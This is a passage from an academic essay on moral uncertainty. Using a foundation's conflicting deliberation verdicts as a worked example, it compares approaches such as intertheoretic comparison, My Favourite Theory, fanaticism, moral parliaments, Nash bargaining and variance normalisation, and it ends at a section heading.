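In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) compares theories by their content instead of the pattern of their numbers. If pleasure and beauty have value on one theory, and beauty and knowledge on another, then, other things being equal, we can suppose that the reasons to promote beauty are equally strong on both. This explains why some comparisons seem easy, but several overlapping theories can still conflict. Suppose that pleasure and knowledge are worth 1 each on one theory, knowledge and beauty 1 each on a second, and beauty 1 and pleasure 2 on a third. If we match the first two theories on knowledge and the last two on beauty,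 pleasure is worth twice as much on the third theory as on the first. Tarsney's "other things being equal" allows us to drop one of the matches, but we need a further reason to choose which one. And a theory on which only happiness has value shares no value with one on which only virtue does, so there is nothing to match.

MacAskill and colleagues defend a universal scale. They think choiceworthiness is a real property that comes in amounts, as mass is on some accounts of physics, and that its amounts are the same whichever theory is true. Two theories can therefore rank everything alike and still differ in how much is at stake. They give the example of a woman who used to think the welfare of her friends and family mattered more than that of strangers, and now thinks everyone's matters equally. She may have concluded that her friends and family matter less than she thought, or that strangers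 matter more. She ends up with a utilitarian ranking either way, but the stakes are higher in the second case, and it would make sense for her to feel disappointed only in the first.

On this account, a trustee who doesn't know how large the type 3 unit is should spread her credence over several possible sizes, but the result can depend on which units she holds fixed. Suppose she holds types 1 and 2 fixed, and gives 10% credence to the type 3 numbers as returned and 90% to numbers a tenth as large. The totals are 5 for A, 6.18 for B and 6.8 for C, so C wins. Now suppose she holds type 3 fixed, and gives 10% credence to the type 1 and 2 numbers as returned and 90% to numbers ten times as large. The totals are 45.5 for A, 54.78 for B and 47.3 for C, so B wins. Her opinions about the ratio between the units are the same in both cases. To choose between the calculations, she needs opinions about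 the absolute size of each unit, and I can't see what evidence she could have for them.

The universal scale also fits badly with theories that define value by ideal reflection. On these theories, an option's value is just what a person would conclude after such reflection, so there is no amount of choiceworthiness, independent of those conclusions, for two runs of the deliberation to measure.

Stefan Riedener (2019) proposes a constructivist account that needs no such property. He holds that comparisons between theories result from ideally reasonable deliberation about what to do under moral uncertainty. Suppose a trustee has credence only in types 1 and 2. If such deliberation concluded that she should be indifferent between A and C when the two types are equally probable, ten units on one would equal ten units on the other. If it concluded that she should be indifferent when type 1 was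 twice as probable, a type 2 unit would count double. The obvious objection is that she wanted the exchange rate to work out what to do, but on this account she has to work out what to do first. The foundation faces a further difficulty because the account requires another idealised deliberation, and different runs of it may produce different exchange rates.

Carr tried to avoid the problem in an earlier article, *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), by leaving theories out. A trustee would divide her credence among hypotheses about how choiceworthy the options are, all on one scale, and average over those. In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) replies that the comparisons still need justification, whether or not they are between theories, though he thinks Carr's method can still work. His point about justification seems right, since a trustee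 who puts "C is better than A by 100" and "A is better than C by 10" on one scale has already decided how a type 3 run compares with a type 1 run.

Makins would have the agent ask how much she would want each option if a given theory were true, rather than how much value the theory gives it. Her desires are all on one scale because they are all hers. In his example, a lottery winner is 40% confident in an impartial theory on which a malaria charity scores 1,000 and her family 10, and 60% confident in a theory on which the charity scores 40 and her family 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 424 and the family's is 40. But she may find that, even if the impartial theory were true, her desire to give to the charity would have a strength of only 60, against 40 for her family. If her desires match the scores on the other theory, the totals are 48 for the charity and 52 for her family,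 so her family gets the money.

Richard Bradley, whom Makins discusses, argues that it makes no sense to compare desires across suppositions in this way, because a supposition is a standpoint from which one evaluates things. Makins answers that we have no trouble comparing beliefs across suppositions, such as whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test. I find this fairly convincing, but the proposal suits a lottery winner better than the foundation. The trustees ran idealised deliberations because they distrusted their own reactions, and on Makins's account those reactions would determine how much each deliberation counts.

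### Runs that start from the same person

The debate so far has mostly been about theories that different people might hold. Several runs that start from one trustee have more in common than such theories do, because she already trades some goods off against others before she reflects, and each run changes only some of these judgements. If two runs leave the same judgement unchanged, it may seem natural to treat the difference in value it concerns as equal in both, and to use that difference as the unit for comparing them.

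Ordinary talk supports this to some extent. MacAskill and colleagues note that we understand the claim that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it's outrageous. This claim compares how wrong stealing is on her old view with how wrong it is on her new one. They also think such comparisons are easiest when two views differ on a single issue, because we naturally assume the stakes are the same on everything else.

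To test the idea, suppose a trustee lives in a world of 6 billion people, and one of her runs ends in total utilitarianism and another in average utilitarianism. The two runs differ on population size, but they agree on everything when the number of people is fixed, including how to divide money between schools and clinics. Making one person happier by one unit adds 1 to the total and one six-billionth to the average. If the trustee treats these as the same amount of value, she has to multiply the second run's numbers by 6 billion.

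In Hedden's case, the policy still gains 6 billion × h on the total view, but it now loses 3 billion × h on the average view. The trustee should reject it if she is more than two-thirds confident in the average view, a much less extreme threshold than 99.9999999916%.

However, the runs also agree on everyday trade-offs in a world of 24 billion people. If she matches the views there, she multiplies by 24 billion, and the loss on the average view becomes 12 billion × h. She should then reject the policy if she is more than one-third confident in the average view. This is the same problem as with Annie and Betty, because agreement on everyday trade-offs gives a different exchange rate for each population size.

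Both runs began in the world of 6 billion, which gives the trustee a reason to prefer the rate from that world. Two theories in a textbook have no such shared starting point. But I think a shared starting point is weaker than a common unit, because a trustee with the same character who began reflecting after the population had grown would get a different rate, and it would be strange if the date she started reflecting affected how much is at stake.

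A run could also make all its values larger or smaller without changing their ratios. MacAskill and colleagues describe Ursula, who believed that doing harm was ten times as wrong as allowing it and now thinks they are equally wrong. She may have decided that allowing harm is worse than she thought, or that doing it is less bad. They suggest that a person's reasons for changing her view can help settle which version to believe. A utility function doesn't include those reasons, so the trustees would have to ask each run to report what had changed and why.

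They could also ask about something ordinary, such as how much it would be worth to keep one clinic open for a year. Suppose the answer is 1 in runs of types 1 and 2. If it is also 1 in type 3, there is some reason to keep type 3's large numbers, and C wins. If it is 10, there is equal reason to divide those numbers by ten, and B wins. Either answer would be better evidence than the numbers in the original table, provided the runs started from the same trustee and none of them changed the trustee's view of clinics. If different trustees carried out the runs, there is no shared starting point, and the problem becomes the one economists have long had with comparing how strongly different people want things.

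### Verdicts that only rank the options

Averaging also fails if a run returns only a ranking, because one can't multiply "second place" by 0.5. Carr calls this the hard problem of comparing theories, and calls the missing exchange rate the easy problem.

Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* considers three ways to combine verdicts that differ in structure. One is to assign numbers to the options in a ranking. Suppose the type 1 runs had returned only the order A, B, C, and the trustees filled in 10, 5 and 0. If they also divided the type 3 numbers by ten, the totals would be 5 for A, 4.5 for B and 5 for C. B would come last because of the invented 5. With the 8 that type 1 actually gives it, B totals 6 on the same scale and comes first.

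Alternatively, the trustees could ignore the numbers they have and treat every verdict as a ranking. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule, a voting method in which an option scores one point on each theory for every option it beats, with the points weighted by credence in that theory. In the foundation's case, A and C each get 2 points with a weight of 0.5, and B gets 1 point from every run, so all three tie at 1.

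Tarsney tentatively defends combining the verdicts in stages, starting with those that have similar structures and then combining the results. The trustees could average types 2 and 3, which gives the order C, B, A, and then combine this with type 1's order of A, B, C. As each order has half the credence, the Borda rule gives another three-way tie. The first stage uses the numbers, but the second uses only the order they produce. Tarsney thinks that all these approaches have serious drawbacks and that this one is the least bad.

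Carr doubts that any plausible moral theory provides only a ranking. Suppose someone can donate $5,000 to a malaria charity, donate $4,999, or bomb a school. A theory with nothing but a ranking puts the school last, but there is no sense in which the bombing is a lot worse than the smaller donation, and the smaller donation only a little worse than the larger. She thinks it may never be rational to give such a theory any credence. Most theories that seem to be rankings probably contain some rough information about size, which she represents with a range of numbers instead of a single one. (For a theory that really is only a ranking the range has no limits, and a rule that averages over it may exclude only options that some other option matches on every view and beats on at least one. None of the foundation's options would be excluded.)

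This suggests the trustees should go back to any run that returned a ranking and ask whether B is nearly as good as the run's first choice or nearly as bad as its last. They might get a usable answer.

### Refusing to compare

Someone who thinks the exchange rates are meaningless could instead follow My Favourite Theory, the rule that one should do whatever is best according to the theory in which one has the most credence. For the foundation, that means following type 1, which has five of the ten runs, and spending everything on people alive now. The rule needs no common unit and works even when theories only rank the options. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman (2014) defend a refined version, in which less credible theories count only when the more credible ones leave the choice open.

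The main difficulty is deciding what counts as one theory. Suppose the trustees looked more closely at the five type 1 runs and found small differences in how much they valued a grant that nobody was considering. If these differences split the runs into groups of two, two and one, type 2 would become the largest group, with three runs. Under the rule, the trustees would then spend everything on future generations, even though nothing relevant to the choice had changed.

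Gustafsson and Torpman propose that two theories are the same only if the person deciding is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues object that each theory would then get very little credence. They imagine Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism that agree about the choice in front of her. Utilitarianism is her favourite theory, so under the rule she should ignore the rest. Long deliberations would probably never agree on every possible choice, so by this standard each of the foundation's ten runs would be a separate theory, and there would be no favourite.

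The trustees could instead ask which option is most likely to be right. The answer doesn't depend on how anyone sorts the runs, but A and C tie, and B has no chance. The same is true of any rule that only counts first choices. If exchange rates are meaningless, it may be unfair to criticise these rules for ignoring the stakes. But they also ignore the fact that B is most of the way from C to A on type 1, which one can see without an exchange rate.

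### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Even with a common unit, a theory that hardly anyone believes can determine which option has the highest expected choiceworthiness. Philosophers call this fanaticism. If the foundation's numbers are all on one scale, and types 1 and 2 keep their relative credences, C has the highest total whenever type 3's credence is above about 3.7%. If the type 3 numbers were a thousand times larger, a credence of one in 25,000 would be enough.

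Some theories seem to involve infinite stakes. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, on which the lie is worth 9.99, and gives the other 1% to a view on which lying is never permissible. If we represent the lie's value on that second view as minus infinity, its expected choiceworthiness is also minus infinity, and would remain so even if he were 99.9999% confident in utilitarianism.

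Ross, who raised the problem, considered accepting such conclusions. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this isn't an option, because the rule stops working altogether. Doug should also have some credence in a view on which it is absolutely wrong to let the ten people die, so keeping quiet has a value of minus infinity as well. Most options are infinitely good on some view and infinitely bad on another, so their expected value is undefined.

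Ross also suggested that a reasonable person would give fanatical theories no credence, or only an infinitely small one. But someone with zero credence in a theory has decided in advance that no evidence could change her mind, not even learning that all the most thoughtful people she knows had come to accept it after long reflection. This objection seems especially strong in the trustees' case, because they treat idealised deliberations as evidence about values. If one of their runs returned an absolute prohibition on lying, it would be odd for them to give it zero credence.

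MacAskill and colleagues mainly respond that fanaticism also arises from uncertainty about facts. Someone who gives any credence to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers faces the same difficulty. They think that whatever solves the factual problem will probably solve the moral one, and admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution. They also suggest that we could treat an absolute prohibition on lying as a mere ranking, with lies below everything else but no infinite gap. This removes the infinity, but brings back the problems with rankings.

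Another response is to limit how large values can be, though Makins notes that this raises disputes of its own. On his account, the agent's desires usually provide enough protection, because even if a theory with astronomical stakes were true, most people wouldn't want anything astronomically more than they want other things. If somebody did, Makins doesn't think it would be so bad for the theory to control her decisions.

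Rescaling the verdicts to the same range or variance would also limit each one's influence, as would treating the decision as a bargain between them. Repeating the deliberation more times wouldn't help. Each run would have a smaller share of the credence, but the chance that at least one returned an enormous value would rise. If one run in a thousand gave C a value of a million, and the trustees took that number at face value, it would add 1,000 to C's total, whereas the ten original runs together gave C a total of 23.

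## Moral parliaments and bargaining, from 2009

Instead of averaging the verdicts, the trustees could have delegates negotiate on their behalf. In a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) imagined a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote. Bostrom suggested that someone uncertain between the theories should do what the parliament decides. He was working on the idea with Toby Ord, and called it a metaphor that seemed roughly right, though he didn't think it was literally correct.

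Suppose someone gives 10% probability to total utilitarianism and 90% to moral egoism, the view that she should look after only her own interests. Her parliament would mostly vote for whatever benefits her. But the utilitarian delegates care far more about some issues than the egoists do, and can get their way on those issues by giving up their influence on everything else. So she might donate part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live completely selfishly.

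If the trustees use each type's share of the runs as its credence, a parliament of 100 has 50 delegates for type 1, 30 for type 2 and 20 for type 3. Rescaling each verdict so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1 makes the delegates' bargaining easier to follow and leaves the preferences unchanged.

| Verdict | Delegates | A: people alive now | B: split | C: future generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
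| Type 1 | 50 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Type 2 | 30 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Type 3 | 20 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

### Why the delegates expect a lottery

Under ordinary majority voting, a bloc with 51 of the 100 seats could ignore everyone else. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes. An option with ten votes would then have a 10% chance, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. Unknown to the delegates, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, which avoids the drawbacks of leaving the decision to chance.

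Newberry and Ord developed the idea at greater length in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) and adopted this voting rule, which they call proportional chances voting. Real members of parliament would soon notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't.

If every delegate in the foundation's parliament votes for her favourite, A and C each have a 50% chance, and the expected value is 0.5 for each type of verdict. The delegates for types 1 and 2 can do better by agreeing to vote for B. That gives B an 80% chance and C a 20% chance, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for type 1 and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68 for type 2. The expected value for type 3 falls to 0.28, but the other delegates don't need the consent of type 3's delegates. The parliament then counts the votes and chooses B.

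The type 3 delegates could try to break up this alliance by offering 15 of their votes to A, on condition that type 1 goes back to voting for A. A would then have 65 votes and C would have 35. Type 1 would get 0.65 and type 3 would get 0.35, so both prefer this to the alliance. Type 2 could respond by letting ten type 1 delegates vote for A while the other seventy members of the alliance vote for B, which gives type 1 0.66. Neither Bostrom nor Newberry and Ord specify when the offers stop, so B is a plausible result but not guaranteed.

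Newberry and Ord's own example is loose in the same way. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her parliament has 40 delegates who count only human welfare, 30 who also count vertebrates, 10 who count all animals including clams, and 20 who hold that eating pork is always wrong. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly settle on the curry, because nobody strongly objects to it. But only 10 delegates strongly object to the linguine, and 30 like it best, so it is hard to see why the linguine wouldn't win.

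Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that expected choiceworthiness misses. Suppose three options are worth (10, 1), (1, 10) and (5, 5), where each pair gives an option's value on two theories. Expected choiceworthiness never picks the third option, whatever the credences and the exchange rate, because one of the extremes always does better. Newberry and Ord suggest that a parliament might pick it, but under proportional chances voting it wouldn't. With equal credences, the delegates expect 5.5 each without a deal, so they would lose by accepting 5. With unequal credences, at least one side would still lose. With equal credences, they would agree to a compromise worth 7 to each, but expected choiceworthiness can pick that too.

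### Trading one issue for another

Bargaining is more useful when the parliament decides several things at once. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. The first number in each pair is the value on the utilitarian theory.

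| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Give to homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

The utilitarian delegates care mostly about the money, and the common-sense delegates care mostly about the killing. If each side concedes the issue it cares less about, Jenny lets two people die and gives to reduce extinction risk, an outcome worth 9 to both. If the parliament decides the issues separately, neither side has anything to trade, and each decision is modelled as a fair coin toss. The expected value is then 0 on both theories, and there is a one-in-four chance that Jenny kills someone and neglects extinction risk, which is worth −9 on both.

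A delegate only has to know which issues matter most on her own theory, so nobody has to compare a unit of utilitarian value with a unit of common-sense moral value.

### A formula for the bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replaced the speeches and votes with a rule from economics. The mathematician John Nash proposed the original version in 1950, for bargainers of equal standing. He proved that it is the only rule to meet four conditions, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, set out:

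- Changing the unit or zero of a bargainer's utility function doesn't change the result.
- No available outcome is better for one bargainer and at least as good for everyone else.
- Bargainers in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that they wouldn't have agreed on doesn't change what they agree on.

The version with credences chooses the option or lottery that maximises

Π (u_i − d_i)^{p_i}.

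Here u_i is the value of the outcome according to verdict i, p_i is the credence in that verdict, and d_i is the value, by the same verdict, of the disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails. Π denotes the product of the terms. The chosen outcome must be at least as good as the disagreement point according to every verdict.

The choice of units doesn't affect the result. If someone replaces u_i with αu_i + β, then d_i becomes αd_i + β. The β cancels in the difference, and the whole product is multiplied by α^{p_i}, which is the same for every option, so the winner doesn't change. With the foundation's original numbers, in which type 3 gives C a value of 100, every product is about 15.8 times as large as with the numbers from 0 to 1, but the bargain is the same. A verdict therefore can't gain influence just because its numbers are large, which removes one common source of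 fanaticism.

The trustees still have to say what happens if the bargaining fails. Suppose they would draw one of the ten runs at random and follow it, which gives each type a disagreement value of 0.5. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that a proposed deal gives to A, B and C.

1. Type 1 accepts only if a + 0.8b is at least 0.5.
2. Type 3 accepts only if 0.1b + c is at least 0.5.
3. Adding these together, a + 0.9b + c must be at least 1.
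4. But a + b + c is exactly 1, so b must be 0, and a and c must each be 0.5.

So the only acceptable deal is the lottery they would have had anyway, with a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of C. Types 1 and 2 would both gain by moving some of the probability to B, as they did in the parliament, but here type 3 can veto that.

Now suppose that disagreement gives each type the value of its worst option, which is 0 on this scale. (No single grant is worst for everyone, so this is an imaginary outcome.) A drops out of the best deal, because B gives type 1 most of what it wants and gives the other types something. That leaves a lottery between B and C, and the trustees have to maximise

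(0.8b)^{0.5} × (1 − 0.4b)^{0.3} × (1 − 0.9b)^{0.2}.

Setting the slope to zero gives 0.36b² − 0.95b + 0.5 = 0, so b is about 0.726. The trustees should choose B with a probability of about 73% and C with about 27%. The product is then about 0.556, compared with 0.5 for an even lottery between A and C and 0.484 for B alone.

### Giving each verdict its own money

A foundation's money is divisible, so another natural outcome when the theories reach no deal is that each gets a share. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, treats each theory as an economic agent who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. Plant (2022) independently arrived at a similar idea in *Wheeling and dealing*.

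Lloyd's main example is a banker who has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. Each theory's agent spends its share of the banker's donations as it likes, so 60% goes to health and 40% to the future. If, on each theory, a dollar to the favoured cause does five times as much good as a dollar to the other, and the theories share a unit, maximising expected choiceworthiness would send all the money to health. Lloyd thinks the proportional split is intuitively right, and Kaczmarek and colleagues note that some large philanthropists seem to work in roughly this way.

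The agents can also trade. In another of Lloyd's cases, Kathleen is choosing both a career and where to donate. On one of her theories, the world most needs people like her to do climate research, and on the other it most needs money for global health. The global health agent can trade some of its working hours for the climate agent's money. Kathleen then spends more of her career on climate research than her credence alone would suggest, and donates only to global health.

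Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's rule to settle such contracts. They describe a donor with equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. She should fund fertility treatment according to total utilitarianism and contraception according to anti-natalism, so if she splits her money between them, the effects cancel out. Bed nets against malaria are worth 3 under both theories, on a scale where each theory's favoured charity is worth 10. The outcome without a deal is worth 0 under each theory, and giving all the money to bed nets is worth 3 under each, so the bargain is to fund bed nets.

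For the foundation, each type would get its share of the money, and types 2 and 3 would both spend theirs on future generations, so half would go to people alive now and half to the future. If B is an even split, this outcome is B, and no lottery over the three options would be better for every type. This is because type 1 would accept a small chance of A or C only if A were at least four times as likely as C, while type 2 would accept one only if C were at least one and a half times as likely as A.

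Lloyd objects to using a random draw as the disagreement point because it gives risk-averse theories a smaller share, and he sees no reason why a theory's attitude to gambles should have that effect. Suppose the global health theory in his main example is risk-averse, so that it values 36% of the money for certain as much as a 60% chance of all of it. Its agent will accept less than 60% to avoid the gamble, and the weighted Nash rule gives it only about half. It gets even less, about 43%, if disagreement means the worst outcome for each side.

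### The exchange rate returns

The foundation's result depends heavily on the disagreement point. In the last row of this table, the trustees would leave the money in the bank if bargaining failed. Types 1 and 2 are assumed to consider this as bad as their worst grant, while type 3 is assumed to consider it almost as good as spending everything on future generations now.

| If the bargaining fails | Value to types 1, 2 and 3 | Result |
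|---|---|---|
| The trustees follow one random run | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | A 50%, C 50% |
| Each type gets its worst outcome | 0, 0, 0 | B 73%, C 27% |
| Each type spends its own share | 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | B |
| The money stays in the bank | 0, 0, 0.9 | C 93%, A 7% |

The credences and preferences are the same in every row. In the last row, type 3 has only a fifth of the credence, but it has a very strong bargaining position because it loses little by waiting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out the general danger that a theory with low credence can still determine the decision if a failure to agree would be terrible on the other theories and only slightly bad on its own.

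The Nash rule also implies a comparison between different verdicts' gains. Near the solution, a small gain for verdict i counts in proportion to p_i/(u_i − d_i). The solution is therefore among the best outcomes on a credence-weighted average, once each verdict's numbers are divided by its gain over the disagreement point. When disagreement means the worst outcome, type 1 gains about 0.58 and type 3 about 0.35. Moving from the worst outcome to the best then counts about 1.7 times as much for type 3 as for type 1, before weighting by credence. The trustees made this comparison, perhaps without noticing, when they chose the disagreement point.

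This might be acceptable if there were a fact about which disagreement point was right. Unions and employers can find out what a strike would cost them, but moral theories don't literally bargain, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They suggest choosing whichever point makes the bargaining theory work best overall. But to judge which results are best, the trustees would need an independent view of how to trade off the verdicts, which is what they hoped the bargain would supply.

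Lloyd has a better answer, because he can explain why each agent starts with its share. But his approach gives the verdicts equal money per unit of credence, and the same share of money can be worth very different amounts to different verdicts. The even split moves type 1 from its worst outcome 80% of the way to its best, but moves type 3 only 10% of the way. Type 3's delegates could reasonably object to measuring fairness in dollars, especially as they would much prefer a one-in-five chance of the whole sum.

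An option that nobody wants can also change the result. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah is deciding which of several grants to make. He has some credence in a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and some in one that counts only humans. On the first and second theories respectively, cash transfers are worth (10, 10), promoting veganism (20, 0) and eradicating a disease (15, 9). A fourth applicant proposes painful and probably useless experiments on rats, worth (−50, 0).

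Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in both theories, and the disagreement point is the worst value on each. Without the rat proposal, that point is (10, 0), and eradicating the disease wins with gains of 5 and 9. With the proposal, the point becomes (−50, 0). The product of the gains is then 60 × 10 = 600 for cash transfers and 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease. So Abdullah switches to cash transfers because someone has asked him to fund an experiment he would never consider. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose ignoring any option if another is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. This works in Abdullah's case, but it doesn't justify using the worst remaining value on each theory as the disagreement point.

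### Which decisions to put together

Jenny's case is also an objection to the bargaining approach, because the result depends on whether she treats her two choices as one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In principle she could avoid it by bargaining once over every choice she will ever face, but nobody can do that, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary.

Newberry and Ord accept that this is a serious difficulty. A parliament that takes decisions one at a time can make a series of choices that is worse on every theory than some other series. Its choices can also cycle. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates and rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In votes between pairs, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about which decisions to bring to the parliament, and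 admit that handling all decisions together would be theoretically cleaner but of little practical use.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose treating a person's options as the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should, and the bargain then gives the sensible result. But the rule may not give a unique answer for an organisation. The trustees could decide on this year's grant, a ten-year plan, or a plan that also covers whom they hire, and each could produce a different bargain.

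Grouping helps only when the verdicts differ on which decisions matter most. If the trustees faced the same choice every year for ten years, and each year's grant counted separately, choosing A five times and C five times would give each type exactly what a 50% lottery gives it now, so the type 1 and type 3 delegates would have nothing new to trade.

### Splitting one verdict into several delegates

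Unlike My Favourite Theory, the weighted Nash rule gives the same result when one theory is counted as two. If the trustees split type 1 into two identical verdicts with credences of 0.2 and 0.3, the factor x^{0.5} in the product becomes x^{0.2} × x^{0.3}, which equals x^{0.5}. Similarly, if the 50 type 1 delegates in the parliament are split into two parties, there are still 50 delegates with the same preferences.

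However, Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original rule, without credences as exponents. In their approach, credence instead determines what each representative owns. They regard the difference between the two rules as unimportant for their purposes, but it can affect the result. Suppose each type gets its worst outcome if bargaining fails. The unweighted rule then gives B a probability of about 48% if the trustees count each type as one bargainer, but 73% if they count each of the ten runs as one, because type 1 then has five factors in the product. Anyone who uses the unweighted rule therefore needs a way to decide when two runs have returned the same verdict.

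### When only one act is possible

A lottery may be a satisfactory result in theory, but the trustees have to make a grant. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss someone who has 10% credence in a theory that tells him to push a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. He can't divide the act in proportion to his credences, so they first suggest a lottery weighted by credence, in which he pushes with a probability of 10%. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

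Their alternative is to let the representatives bargain as if the lottery were real, and then choose the option with the highest probability. This is close to Bostrom's trick. It implies that the man should not push, and that trustees who start from the worst outcomes should choose B. But if they start from a random run, A and C tie at 50%, so the rule permits either and the trustees are back with the two extremes and no guidance on which to choose.

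Choosing the most likely option also restores some of the majority's power. The representatives of a theory with 10% probability bargain as if they had something to lose, which may win them a compromise if one is available. If no compromise is available, they get nothing, however often the same kind of choice comes up.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a different worry about lotteries. Many people who are unsure whether to fund work on poverty or animal welfare want to split their money. The Nash rule recommends this, but apparently for the wrong reason. If value on each theory rises in proportion to spending, the rule ranks an even split and a coin toss for all the money equally, since they have the same expected value on each theory. Few people who want to split would be just as happy with the coin toss.

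In their 2019 working paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. Their published article, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), is less negative. In the passage that Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

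### A parliament in software

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to do the most good, has built a simple moral parliament that anyone can run on a computer. Users of its *Moral Parliament Tool* choose how many delegates to give each worldview, meaning a set of moral theories, values and attitudes to risk. The delegates then allocate money among charitable projects, using a procedure the user selects. These procedures include voting and bargaining, according to the tool's methods supplement, *Metanormative Methods*.

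*Navigating donation dilemmas*, a guide to a later version of the tool that users can adapt to their own questions, explains how a delegate scores a project. To calculate each part of the score, the tool multiplies the proportion of the project's effects that promote something by how important that thing is on the delegate's worldview and by the overall size of those effects. If half of a project's effects reduce animal suffering, the worldview gives animal suffering an importance of 0.4, and the size of the project's effects is 10, this part of the score is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2.

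In an example about which animals to help, Rethink Priorities found that shrimp win if the delegates choose a single kind of recipient by the Borda rule or by ranked-choice voting, in which the least popular option drops out and its votes move to the voters' next choices. Both methods use only the order of the options, but that order depends on the scores. Rethink Priorities describes the assumptions behind the scores as contentious, including how likely the animals are to be sentient and how much welfare they are capable of. It offers the example as a proof of concept.

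Neither voting method would help the foundation's trustees much. The Borda rule produces the three-way tie they have already seen. Under ranked-choice voting, B drops out in the first round because no run ranks it first, and A and C then tie at 50 votes each.

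## Variance normalisation, from 2014

Voting leaves the trustees with a tie because it uses only the order in which each run ranks the grants. They could use the numbers as well, without having to agree on exchange rates, by rescaling every verdict by a fixed rule before averaging. In 2000 Ted Lockhart proposed such a rule, which he called the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In each choice, he treats each theory's best available option as equally right, and does the same with each theory's worst. If a theory rates all the options equally, he gives them all the top score. Economists call this the zero-one rule, and philosophers often call it range normalisation.

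The table for the foundation's parliament already had every verdict on a scale from 0 to 1, so the trustees only have to weight those numbers by credence. A scores 0.5, B scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6, and C scores 0.5. B wins, and the large numbers used in the type 3 runs no longer affect the result.

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) gave a formal defence of the zero-one rule. They weakened the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining people's preferences and showed that, for preferences over lotteries, only this rule meets the weakened conditions. They accept that an option nobody chooses can affect the result. If the only evidence of how strongly someone prefers X to Y is how she compares each of them with other options, then removing some of those options removes evidence.

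Others thought the rule arbitrary. Amartya Sen, objecting to the zero-one rule in economics, pointed out in 1970 that one could just as well give each person's worst option 0 and make the values of her options add up to 1. When everyone has the same number of options, this equalises the gap between the average and the worst. Andrew Sepielli, objecting to Lockhart's version of the rule, later wondered why Lockhart hadn't equalised the gap between the average and the best, though neither he nor Sen was recommending his alternative.

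In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) reply that some rules are better than others, and tentatively conclude that the best one gives every theory the same variance. The idea predates their article. MacAskill and colleagues also recommend it in their book, drawing on MacAskill's 2014 doctoral thesis and unpublished work by Ord.

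Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The type 1 values of 10, 8 and 0 have a mean of 6, so their distances from it are 4, 2 and −6. The squares are 16, 4 and 36, so the variance is 18.67 and the standard deviation is 4.32. Dividing each distance by 4.32 gives scores of 0.93 for A, 0.46 for B and −1.39 for C. After doing the same for types 2 and 3 and weighting by credence, the trustees get −0.09 for A, 0.16 for B and −0.07 for C, so B wins again.

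Each rule amounts to dividing the verdicts by different numbers.

| What the rule equalises | Type 1 divisor | Type 2 divisor | Type 3 divisor | Order of the grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (Lockhart) | 10 | 10 | 100 | B, then A and C tied |
| Best minus average (Sepielli) | 4 | 4.67 | 63.33 | B, A, C |
| Average minus worst (Sen) | 6 | 5.33 | 36.67 | C, B, A |
| Standard deviation | 4.32 | 4.11 | 44.97 | B, C, A |

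The four rules produce four different orders from the same ten runs, and under Sen's rule the trustees would give everything to future generations. The trustees need a reason to prefer one rule over the others.

### Equal say

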